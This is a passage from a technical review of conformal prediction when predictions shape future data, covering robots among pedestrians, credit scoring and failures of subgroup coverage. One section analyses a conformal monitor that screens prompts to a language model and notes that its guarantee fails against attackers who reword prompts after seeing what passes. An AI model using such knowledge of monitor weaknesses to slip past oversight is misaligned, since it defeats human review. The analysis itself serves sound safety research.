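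Their hardest test used a language model with 14 million parameters to propose sequences of 32 symbols and scored them with artificial functions that imitate the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. The method kept this rate near the chosen tolerance while scores continued to improve. With tolerances above 60%, the controlled policies did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. A 60% failure rate is acceptable only when a failure does little harm beyond wasting an evaluation, as in this test.

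In active learning on three data sets, the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% tolerance while still reducing prediction error. The researchers also developed a related procedure for filtering medical claims written by a language model. Among the claims the procedure kept, the share that were false stayed within every target tested, and it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. No policy changed in that test, so it provides no evidence about feedback.

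### Control with high probability

Conformal policy control limits the failure rate averaged over calibration sets, so the failure rate of one laboratory's policy may still exceed the tolerance. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a probability of at most δ that the policy deployed in any round is too risky.

They also approximate the weights differently, using a table with one row per policy and one column per case. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to that case's action. They then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1 (the Sinkhorn algorithm) and use the last row as the weights. This takes every past policy into account without listing orderings.

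Guo and colleagues report small approximation errors in their tests, but the error can be large in tiny examples. Suppose an older policy chooses action A 75% of the time and a newer one chooses action B 75% of the time. Each policy acts once, and the record contains one A and one B. The probability that the newer policy produced A is 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 10%. The rows and columns of the table of action probabilities already sum to 1, so the Sinkhorn algorithm leaves A's weight at 25%.

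To avoid the optimizer's curse, the method adds a safety margin to the estimated risk of every candidate policy. The margin must cover the largest underestimate among all the candidates. Guo and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly multiplying each case's contribution to the error by random numbers and recording the largest fluctuation each time. If no candidate passes with the margin added, the safe policy stays in place. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, for a fixed, finite list of candidates that give every action some minimum probability.

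| Task | Risk to control | Tolerance α | Allowed failure probability δ | Did earlier data shape the policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | missed cancers | 4% | 10% | yes |
| Stock investment | picking the worst option | 10% | 10% | yes |
| SafetyBench questions | errors among answered questions | 10% | 20% | no |
| Medical claims | false claims among those kept | several values | 20% | no |

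The method had the lowest risk among those compared on the first three tasks, and Guo and colleagues report that it met the high-probability target on all four. On the medical claims, the earlier procedure from conformal policy control kept more claims but exceeded the tolerance too often to meet the stricter target. Only the first two tasks involve feedback. The SafetyBench task used a fixed sequence of model versions, so it tests ordinary shift. The breast cancer task started with 50 cases and added 20 per round. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it offers no assurance in early rounds like these, which matter most for safety.

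### When the choice decides which outcomes are recorded

In these examples, the laboratory eventually measures every molecule it chooses. But choosing one option often means never observing the outcomes of the others. For example, a model might predict a molecule's yield by route A and by route B, but the laboratory follows only one route and never learns what the other would have yielded.

Half of the molecules are simple and half are complex. The laboratory uses route B for 90% of the simple ones but only 10% of the complex ones. If the prediction sets for route B cover 95% of simple molecules and 45% of complex ones, coverage in the route B records is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but coverage across all molecules is only 70%. Comparing the two routes requires the 70% figure, which is called counterfactual coverage because it includes outcomes that nobody observed.

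*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a gap can persist no matter how much data is recorded. In the paper's simulations, the standard online update kept coverage of the recorded outcomes on target. But for an action whose probability of being selected could fall as low as 0.1%, prediction sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only about 42% of those the action would have produced.

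Their correction divides each recorded miss by the probability of the choice that revealed it. A miss on a complex molecule made by route B then counts 10 times and a miss on a simple one 1.11 times, while rounds without route B count as zero. In the example, the weighted miss rate is

0.5 × 0.9 × 5% / 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 55% / 0.1 = 30%,

which matches the true counterfactual coverage of 70%. Each action has its own working level, which the method updates with these weighted misses.

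Rare choices make the updates noisy. With a step size of 0.005 and a 90% target, an ordinary miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, but a miss weighted 100 times lowers it by 0.4995, which makes the next set contain everything. The step size must therefore shrink with the lowest selection probability. If that probability is 1%, 20,000 rounds provide about 200 observations of the rarest action, and the bound allows an error of roughly 7 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

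A second version adds a model of how likely each prediction set is to miss the true label. This version's bias is proportional to the product of the errors in that model and in the selection probability, so it is zero if either is exactly right. If the model is off by 0.10 and the laboratory estimates a selection probability of 0.25 when the truth is 0.20, the bias is 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.25, or 2 percentage points.

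Both versions require the record to include everything that influenced the choice. If chemists avoid route B for molecules that look unstable but do not record that judgment, reweighting cannot recover the missing outcomes. Every action must also have some minimum probability of being chosen, so a laboratory that always picks the route with the better prediction cannot use the method. Qiao and colleagues report large improvements in simulations with biased selection, but the gains varied across their seven test settings, which included website recommendations and financial portfolios.

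### Paying for labels

An online update can work with very little feedback, because it uses only whether the last set succeeded. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ride-sharing platform that decides which drivers to contact. The platform learns whether any of them took the ride, but not which other drivers would have. This feedback is enough to hold the long-run success rate at its target for any sequence of requests.

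Some systems get no feedback on their predictions. For example, a cheap monitor may screen prompts to a language model and pass difficult ones to a human reviewer. The reviewer provides the correct labels for those prompts, but nobody checks the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In each round, its method either outputs a prediction set or requests the label, but never both.

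The set contains every label whose probability is within m of the most likely label's. With m = 0 it normally contains only the most likely label, and with m = 1 it contains every label.

1. With probability ε, request the label and output no set.
2. Otherwise, draw a value of m at random, favouring those with the best estimated record, and output the corresponding set.
3. After a request, work out what each value of m would have earned. A miss earns 0 and a hit earns 1 − m(1 − β), so smaller sets earn more. Divide each value's shortfall from 1 by ε, so that the few checked rounds also stand in for the unchecked ones.

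The coverage guarantee follows from comparing total earnings. The setting m = 1 never misses, so it earns β in every round. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with ε = T^(−1/3) and a suitable learning rate, the method's expected earnings over T rounds fall short of the best fixed m by at most (1 + 2√ln K) × T^(2/3), where K is the number of values of m. No round earns more than 1, and a round earns something only if it has a set that contains the truth. Hence

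expected coverage ≥ β − (1 + 2√ln K) / T^(1/3).

This measure counts every label request as a miss. With 11 values of m, β = 0.9 and a million rounds, the method requests 1% of the labels and guarantees about 86% coverage.

Skalse and colleagues also tested the method under distribution shift and on adversarially reworded safety prompts, and concluded that it can control coverage and set size even in very difficult conditions. Rewording makes the task harder because the prediction sets must make up for more of the classifier's mistakes. In an invented example, a monitor sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, and its classifier is right about 80% of ordinary prompts but only 60% of reworded ones. To reach 90% coverage, the sets must include the right label for half of the classifier's mistakes on ordinary prompts and three quarters of its mistakes on reworded ones. A set that contains both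 labels always covers the right one, but it doesn't tell the monitor whether to block the prompt.

The theorem alone guarantees much lower coverage for a short stream of prompts than for a long one. For 15,000 rounds and 11 values of m, the method would request about 4% of the labels and guarantee only 73% coverage with β = 0.9, or 83% with β = 1, which removes any reward for small sets. The theorem also assumes that the stream of prompts is fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to attackers who change their wording after seeing what the monitor lets through.

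## Environments that react to the predictions

People respond to what a model does, whereas a molecule's activity does not change when a laboratory chooses to make it. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk, draws a circle around each predicted position, and plans a path outside the circles. The radius is a conformal threshold, calibrated on prediction errors from earlier encounters. A larger radius makes the robot take a wider detour, and pedestrians may respond by slowing down, stepping aside or crossing earlier than before, so that their movements no longer match the calibration data.

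Recalibrating on the new movements changes the radius and so the robot's path, and people then change their movements again. In an invented example, a robot that plans with radius r needs a radius of 0.6 + 0.5r metres for 90% coverage, perhaps because wide detours make people hesitate. The errors follow the exponential distribution from the hospital example. The robot starts with a radius of zero and recalculates it from the latest data each time.

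| Round | Radius in use | Radius needed for 90% coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.60 m | 0% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.90 m | 78.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 m | 1.05 m | 86.1% |
| 4 | 1.05 m | 1.125 m | 88.3% |
| Eventually | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | 90.0% |

At 1.20 m the robot has reached a stable point, where prediction sets calibrated on the data that result from using them remain valid on those data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of feedback "performative prediction" in 2020.

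### Recalibrating until the sets settle

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate in rounds like these until the threshold stops changing. They prove that the threshold converges to a single stable point if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the threshold changes when people's movements change, and the second is how much the movements change when the threshold does. In the example, the product is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to the stable point.

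They also average each new threshold with the previous one, which helps if recalibration overshoots the stable point. If every extra metre of radius lowers the radius needed by 1.2 m, plain recalibration overshoots by more each round, whereas weighting the old and new radii equally cuts the distance to the stable point to a tenth each round. If every extra metre instead raises the radius needed by 1.5 m, averaging only slows the divergence. The coverage guarantee applies at the stable point, so the robot has to collect data in the earlier rounds without it.

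Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that had to reach their goals without colliding. Only one vehicle used prediction sets in the two-vehicle test, but all three did in the three-vehicle test.

| Simulation | Method | Predictions that missed | Collisions | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed | No prediction sets | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
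| | One calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed | No prediction sets | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was much too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, but missed far too often with three. Repeated calibration halved the detours in the first simulation but made them about 60% longer in the second. In 200 test runs with two vehicles, the three methods with prediction sets had 0, 1 and 3 collisions, which is too few to rank them.

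With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining fell slightly short of its target, and the prediction sets started to change again when the researchers ran more rounds. The shortfall is probably larger than it looks, because the calibration counts a whole run as a miss if the prediction fails at any moment, while the table counts individual predictions. If 11% of individual predictions miss, the share of runs with at least one miss is probably well above 11%.

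### The cost of coverage at equilibrium

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study how much data is needed for coverage at a stable point. They assume that changing the predictor by a distance d changes the distribution of cases by at most L × d in total variation. For example, suppose a bank lends to applicants whose credit score, between 0 and 1, exceeds a cut-off. If a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by 20 percentage points and the density of scores never exceeds 2, then L = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Moving the cut-off by 0.1 then affects at most 20% of applicants and changes the distribution by at most 0.04.

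Their procedure retrains the predictor on the data that the previous version induced, repeats this until the predictor settles, and then calibrates on fresh data. Retraining converges if L is below 1 and small changes in the data do not cause disproportionate changes in the predictor. If the final predictor is within ε of the stable one, then

coverage at equilibrium ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

With L = 0.5, ε = 0.04 and a 90% target, this is 88%. If the bank keeps the predictor it has just calibrated, the ordinary 90% guarantee holds. Applicants in this model respond to the predictor and not to the conformal threshold, so the fresh calibration data match deployment. This reasoning does not apply to the robot, because a new threshold changes its path.

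Mahrous and Di Pietro show that feedback increases the amount of data needed but not the size of the prediction sets. Suppose the share of borrowers who default is a + Lθ when the bank predicts a share of θ, where L is the strength of the feedback. The stable prediction is a/(1 − L), so any error in estimating a grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Statistical errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so the number of cases needed grows like 1/(1 − L)². By this scaling, L = 0.5 requires 4 times as many cases as no feedback, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as many. In their simulations, the number needed to keep excess misses below 2 percentage points was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. It rose from about 200 without feedback to 525 at L = 0.5. This is an increase of 2.6 times rather than 4 because part of the requirement does not depend on L.

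In an experiment that combined real credit records with simulated manipulation by applicants, the coverage of intervals calibrated on old data fell well below 90% as manipulation increased. The new procedure kept coverage close to 90%, but its intervals were clearly wider.

If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every such environment. For example, an event may happen slightly more often than predicted in one town and slightly less often in another. Retraining pushes the prediction towards 100% in the first town and 0% in the second. If the difference between the towns is small enough, a data set of a given size is not enough to determine which town it came from, so the only safe prediction set contains both outcomes. Useful sets may still be possible in a particular environment with L above 1.

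L also depends on units. Measuring the bank's cut-off in percentage points divides L by 100 without changing how applicants behave. A value below 1 is therefore reassuring only if the user knows how far retraining moves the predictor when the data change.

### Enlarging the sets before each change of policy

A robot among pedestrians needs to be safe in every round, including those before its radius settles. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) provide a safety guarantee for each round. Their car plans all its controls in advance and does not react during a run. The radius has to cover the pedestrian's largest deviation from the predicted path during the run.

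The researchers build on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges a threshold so that it stays valid if someone alters the data by a limited amount. Here, the car's new policy alters the pedestrian's path. They assume that changing the car's controls by at most d at every moment moves the pedestrian by at most βd.

1. Start with a radius r that is large enough to be safe, and run the resulting policy many times.
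2. Calculate a calibrated radius q from these runs, at a slightly stricter level that allows for having only one calibration set. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the method uses the 939th smallest of 1,000 errors.
3. Choose a new radius r′ of at least q + β × (change in policy), and plan the next policy with it.

The third step is circular because the change in policy depends on the new radius. The planner can search over possible radii and replan for each. A faster version assumes that changing the radius by one metre changes the controls by at most a fixed amount. Multiplying this amount by β gives κ, the furthest a pedestrian can move in response to a one-metre change in radius. The requirement becomes

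r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For κ below 1, its smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r. With r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 m. The radius shrinks by 0.8 m, which can move the pedestrian by at most another 0.2 m, so 1.2 m is enough. If the pedestrian were more sensitive, with κ = 0.9, the radius would shrink only to about 1.5 m.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α if the planner can find a path outside the enlarged circles. This guarantee applies to each round separately. With δ = 5%, the error allowances add up to 100% after 20 rounds, so the theorem cannot guarantee that every round will be safe. The actual risk is much lower because, by the Beta law, about the 916th smallest error would already give the required confidence.

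Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3, a stable point exists, and the calibration sets keep growing. They tested the method in two simulations with a 90% target. In the first, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, a reaction the predictor ignored. With the enlarged radius, coverage stayed on target as the radius shrank to about 0.78. When the car recalibrated without the enlargement, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. The likely reason is that the car first kept so far away that it barely disturbed the pedestrian, and the resulting small prediction errors then led it to drive much closer. Two methods that never recalibrated used a radius of about 0.54 and also had coverage near zero.

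In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds, while coverage stayed above 90%. The test runs had no collisions, but neither did those of the methods without the enlargement. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions, so the test provides little evidence that the enlargement improves safety. The simulation also used κ = 0.6, outside the range of the convergence theorem. The proof still explains the steady shrinkage, because at this κ the distance to a stable point falls by at least a quarter per round, ignoring sampling error, as long as the radius only shrinks.

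### A separate threshold for each kind of encounter

The two iterative methods collect new data after every change of policy. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) calibrate only once, for a car that replans at every time step (model predictive control). Their predictor takes the car's planned controls as an input, so it can predict different pedestrian reactions to fast and slow approaches. They divide the possible encounters into regions by car position, pedestrian position and planned controls, and calculate a threshold for each.

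A new policy can still change the mix of encounters within a region. Wang and colleagues assume that the distribution of errors changes by at most L_R in total variation per unit of distance between encounters. The shift within a region of diameter Δ is then at most L_R × Δ, and the method adds this amount to the target coverage. With an 85% target and L_R × Δ = 0.05, it uses the 90% quantile of the calibration errors. The theorem no longer applies for this target once L_R × Δ reaches 0.15. Smaller regions need less correction but contain fewer calibration cases.

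The plan determines the region, and the region determines the threshold, so the planner alternates between improving the plan with fixed thresholds and looking up the thresholds for the new plan. If the new plan violates those thresholds, the planner returns to the previous plan.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated crosswalk, using pedestrian movement rules from earlier work that had checked them against recorded movements. The collision rate was about 3.5% without an allowance for shift. It fell to 0.3% as they raised the assumed L_R, but the error bounds also grew.

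They also compared the method with a planner based on adaptive conformal inference, using 1, 5 or 9 pedestrians. With a simple vehicle model, the new method succeeded in 99.5% to 100% of runs, and the adaptive planner in 92.5% to 97%. The vehicle also drove faster under the new method, averaging 12.5 metres per second with one pedestrian, compared with 9.6 under the adaptive planner. With a more complex vehicle model, both succeeded in every run. The planners used different optimisation methods, so the thresholds may not account for the whole difference. Planning with the simple vehicle model took 105 to 117 milliseconds, slightly longer than the simulation's 100-millisecond control interval.

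Larger regions led to more collisions, because the many small errors at low speeds diluted the larger errors at high speeds. With a correct L_R, the growing allowance should have compensated for this, so the allowance in that test was probably too small.

### Finding the sensitivity limit

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β based on how much the car and pedestrian can affect each other in one time step. These effects compound over the run. In the car–pedestrian simulation, the formula gives a β of about 190, even if the two never come closer than the required distance of 0.8. Changing the car's speed by 0.01 moves the car by at most 0.05 over the whole run, but the formula would add 1.9 to the radius, more than twice the radius's final value.

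The researchers acknowledge that the formula can be far too conservative and suggest estimating the limit from data. An operator would try several radii and record the largest change in the pedestrian's path relative to the change in policy. But β describes how the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would respond to two policies. That comparison can be made in a simulator, which can repeat an encounter with the same random numbers, but not in a street test.

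Abrupt decisions are a more basic problem. Suppose a pedestrian waits if a car approaches at 8 metres per second or faster, and otherwise crosses and ends up 5 metres away. Testing at 7 and 9 metres per second gives an estimated sensitivity of 2.5 metres per unit of speed, while testing at 7.9 and 8.1 gives 25. The estimate grows without limit as the two test speeds close in on 8 from either side.

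Wang and colleagues recognise that pedestrians who switch between yielding and crossing can cause sharp shifts. They suggest using the largest sensitivity everywhere or a separate value for each region. Neither helps if the error distribution jumps at the switch, because a smaller region does not reduce the jump. Raising L_R until collisions become rare finds a good setting for the simulator but does not measure how sensitive real pedestrians are.

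Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments and, if it is too high, limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions. A pilot shows responses only to the policies it includes, and people may react differently once they are used to the robot.

An operator who doesn't know the sensitivity limit can still check a policy after trying it. If the robot has run with radius r and the radius q calibrated from those runs is no larger than r, then r is large enough for that policy. The robot can keep using the policy with the stated confidence as long as future encounters resemble the test runs. The operator needs the sensitivity limit to guarantee safety before the first run of a new policy.

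## Why a valid average can hide a failing subgroup

At its stable radius of 1.20 m, the delivery robot has 90% coverage over all the pedestrians it meets. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the circles could miss every child and still reach 90%, as long as they never miss an adult. The guarantee allows this because marginal coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each group,

marginal coverage = π₁c₁ + π₂c₂ + … ,

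where π₁ is the first group's share of all cases and c₁ is the coverage within it.

The same formula limits how badly any one group can fare. A group with share π and miss rate m adds π × m to the overall miss rate, which is at most α. Hence

m ≤ α/π.

| Group's share of cases | Highest possible miss rate, 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
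| 10% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bound is reached only if the sets cover everyone outside the group, but they can miss everyone in a small group with very little overcoverage elsewhere. If the sets miss everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the population, covering about 94.7% of the others is enough for 90% overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals for a drug's effect are wrong for every patient under 25. By the bound, this can happen if those patients make up at most 5% of the practice.

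In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. Coverage was 89.8% overall but differed widely between classes, with 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, the 39-point shortfall for water jugs lowers overall coverage by only about 0.04 points.

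### Larger scores or too few cases

A group's coverage can fall below the target because its scores are larger than other people's, or because it has too few calibration cases to set its own threshold. More data helps only with the second problem.

Suppose 90% of the hospital's patients are routine, with an average error of 1 day, and 10% are complex, with an average error of 3 days. Both errors follow the exponential distribution from earlier. A common threshold of 2.7 days gives 90% coverage overall, but it covers 93.4% of routine patients and only 59.6% of complex ones. Complex patients would need a threshold of 6.9 days for 90% coverage. A million calibration cases would only make the estimate of the 2.7-day threshold more precise. If complex patients made up 1% instead of 10%, their coverage would fall to 54%, because they would have almost no influence on the common threshold.

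A group can also have large scores without being hard to predict. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the input and outcome are independent standard normal variables. The score is larger for rarer combinations of input and outcome, so with a 90% target the method keeps all combinations inside a circle of radius 2.15. At an input of 0, the prediction set runs from −2.15 to 2.15 and covers 97% of outcomes. At an input of 2, it runs from −0.78 to 0.78 and covers 56%, and beyond 2.15 it is empty. The outcome is equally predictable at every input, so the choice of score alone causes the low coverage at rare inputs.

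A separate threshold for the group removes the problem of larger scores if the group has enough calibration cases. The threshold is finite only if the group has at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 of them.

| Target coverage | Smallest group with a finite threshold | Calibration set that would contain that many, on average, from a 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 900 |
| 95% | 19 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 9,900 |
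| 99.9% | 999 | 99,900 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 999,900 |

The last column gives averages, so a hospital needs more cases if it wants to be confident of reaching the minimum. To be 95% sure of getting 9 patients from a group that makes up 1% of cases, it needs about 1,440 calibration cases. With fewer group cases than the minimum, a user can keep the prediction sets finite by using the largest of the group's n scores as the threshold, but coverage then averages only n/(n+1), whatever the target. That is 83% with 5 cases and 95% with 20.

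The same minimum applies to a whole calibration set when the target is very strict (*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, 2026). *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests flood forecasts for the river Aare in Bern and finds that the ordinary conformal interval is infinite at the 99.99% level. A finite interval at that level requires an assumption about how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

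The Beta law implies that a group's coverage can be far off target even when the group has the minimum number of cases. For a class with 10 cases and a 90% target, Ding and colleagues put the probability of coverage below 80% at 10.7%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, suggests keeping at least about 100 cases in a typical category.

Small subgroups often have large scores, since a model that has seen few cases of a rare disease will probably predict it poorly. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when classes differ in size, ordinary conformal prediction tended to overcover the majority class and undercover the minority class.

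### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Ideally, each patient's prediction set would contain the true outcome with 90% probability given everything in that patient's record. That would protect every group that staff can define from the records. Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman, that no method can guarantee this coverage for all possible distributions and still give useful sets.

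The proof compares two populations that the data cannot tell apart.

1. Pick a range of inputs so narrow that only one patient in a million falls within it. With 1,000 past records, the probability that none of them comes from this range is 99.9%.
2. Imagine a second population that differs only within this range, where stays are spread evenly over an enormous span of days.
3. The records nearly always look the same in both populations, so the method gives the same intervals in both.
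4. In the second population, an interval of any ordinary length almost always misses patients in the range. To cover 90% of them, the method must give them enormous intervals about 90% of the time, and so it must do the same in the first population.

Because the span in step 2 can be as large as we like, Vovk's version of the theorem implies that the sets have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, even if the real population is well behaved. For classification, each label must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With the nine tissue types from the earlier experiment and a 90% target, the average set would contain at least 8.1 labels. A method can reach this minimum by listing all nine labels 90% of the time and none otherwise.

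The theorem does not apply to inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. For example, if the only input is which of two wards a patient is in, each ward has many past records and can have its own threshold. Useful sets are also possible under stronger assumptions about the data, such as that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. Lei and Wasserman construct sets whose coverage approaches the target at every input as the amount of data grows, provided the distribution is smooth enough. A hospital with limited records has to assume that smoothness without being able to verify it.

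### The price of protecting every large group

Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker guarantee is practical. It requires coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up a share δ or more of the population. One way to achieve this is to raise the marginal coverage target to 1 − αδ. By the α/π bound, a group with share δ then has a miss rate of at most αδ/δ = α. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the hospital would need 99.5% marginal coverage.

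They prove that, with continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better. To see why, suppose a patient's record determines the length of stay, so the patients whose sets miss form a group definable from the records. If they make up 1% of all patients, adding another 4% from the rest gives a group of 5% with only 80% coverage. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group of that size, misses must make up no more than 0.5% of all patients. The hospital can't tell from its data whether its misses follow such a pattern, because no exact combination of inputs occurs twice.

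The theorem puts a lower limit on the average length of the intervals. Suppose errors are equally likely in either direction and their size follows the same exponential distribution for every patient. Ordinary 90% intervals would extend 2.3 times the average error on either side of the prediction, and intervals with 99.5% coverage would extend 5.3 times. Any method with the guarantee for all 5% groups must therefore make its intervals at least 2.3 times as long on average. In this population, the ordinary intervals already cover every input-defined group correctly. The extra length pays only for the guarantee, which must also hold in populations where some groups fare worse. (The exact theorem also allows a method to save length by sometimes giving an empty set on purpose, but this saves nothing here.)

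The theorem depends on allowing any set of inputs as a group, including one assembled from the exact measurements of the patients with misses. A hospital that names a few groups, such as patients over 80 or patients in one ward, before looking at the calibration data does not need protection against groups built that way. Each named group has a positive probability, so its past members supply scores, and its next member is exchangeable with them. The ranking argument from ordinary conformal prediction then works within the group. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Candès, 2023) presents a guarantee for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones.

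When the list of protected groups is long but doesn't include every possible group, how hard it is to guarantee coverage depends on how flexible the list is. Barber and colleagues measure this flexibility with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of patients from which the listed groups can pick out every possible subset. For groups of the form "everyone within a certain distance of this patient", the VC dimension is the number of measurements per patient plus one. If the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data and there are 1,000 past records, it becomes as hard to meet as a guarantee for all groups once the dimension reaches 2,002. Ten laboratory values give a dimension of 11, but data on the activity of thousands of genes can push it past 2,002.

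Their own method gives nearly the shortest possible intervals if the dimension is far below δn/(log n)² and the errors have the same distribution for all patients. With ten laboratory values and groups containing 5% of patients, the first condition requires hundreds of thousands of records, ignoring constants. Coverage is therefore much easier to guarantee for a few broad groups than for all groups of similar patients. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews more recent research, which mostly relaxes the guarantee or makes further assumptions about the scores.

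### Hazards defined by inputs and hazards defined by outcomes

Staff know in advance which cases belong to a hazardous subgroup when it is defined by inputs, such as a patient's age or a river's current level, but not when it is defined by the true outcome, such as whether a tumour is malignant or a flood is extreme.

Ding and colleagues imagine a system that suggests diagnoses from head scans. Its prediction sets meet the marginal guarantee by containing the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, but they list only common conditions such as concussion and never a brain haemorrhage. This is possible if at most 10% of patients have a haemorrhage. Group-conditional coverage by age or scanner might not reveal the failure either, since haemorrhages could be a small minority in every group.

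*A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* classifies fluorinated chemicals as biologically active or inactive. With a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets contained the true label for 87.0% of all compounds but only 36.3% of the active ones. Since 84.5% of the sets contained a single label, most of the answers would have looked confident to a user.

The same errors can look different depending on how one groups the cases. Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with a target miss rate of 5% and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives averages over eight random splits of the data.

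| Group | Known before the prediction? | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | – | 5.75% |
| Spam | no | 9.06% |
| Genuine email | no | 3.64% |
| Messages with few dollar signs | yes | 6.70% |
| Messages with many dollar signs | yes | 2.86% |

The filter does worse on spam and on messages with few dollar signs, even though spam contains more dollar signs than genuine email. This is probably because the sets often miss spam that looks like ordinary email, and these messages belong to both groups. Spam, the class with more misses, is also the less hazardous one here, because losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

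The impossibility theorems concern coverage at each input, so they do not rule out a coverage guarantee for each true label when there are few labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this class-conditional coverage as achievable with enough data. The method uses a separate threshold for each candidate label, as in the correction for label shift. For photographs, Ding and colleagues consider coverage by class more natural than coverage at each input. A photograph of a dog always shows a dog, so its label is not random once the image is known.

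When outcomes are not yet known, a forecaster can group cases by predicted risk instead. For example, the forecaster can calibrate separately on days with a high predicted flood risk. But that group excludes floods on days when the model predicted a low risk.

### Why correct intervals still miss extreme outcomes

If coverage is right at every input, it is right in every group defined by inputs, but it can still be very low among extreme outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a simple model.

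The model can be applied to a river's water level, measured in standard deviations from its average. A third of the variance comes from conditions the forecaster knows, such as rain upstream, and the rest is unpredictable. The forecaster knows the exact distribution of the level under those conditions and gives an interval of 1.34 on either side of the forecast, which has 90% coverage whatever the conditions. The coverage for a given actual level can be calculated from Lerch and colleagues' formula for the distribution of the forecast given the outcome.

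| Actual level | Average forecast on such days | Coverage on such days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 8% |

A level of 3 usually follows a forecast of about 1, with an interval that ends at 2.34. That upper end is correct, because the level exceeds 2.34 on only 5% of the days with a forecast of 1. Extreme levels mostly occur when an unpredictable surge adds to a moderately high expected level, and the 90% intervals are too narrow to include surges of that size. The forecaster can't tell in advance on which days the level will reach 3, so to cover 90% of those days, the intervals would have to extend 2.6 above the forecast every day, almost twice as far as they do now.

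Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, simulated an outcome with many small values and a few large ones. At a target coverage of 90%, they compared ordinary conformal intervals, based on absolute errors, with intervals from the log-normal model that had generated the data.

| Outcomes | Intervals from the correct model | Ordinary conformal intervals |
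|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| Lowest quarter | 82% | 99% |
| Second quarter | 98% | 98% |
| Third quarter | 98% | 99% |
| Highest quarter | 82% | 64% |

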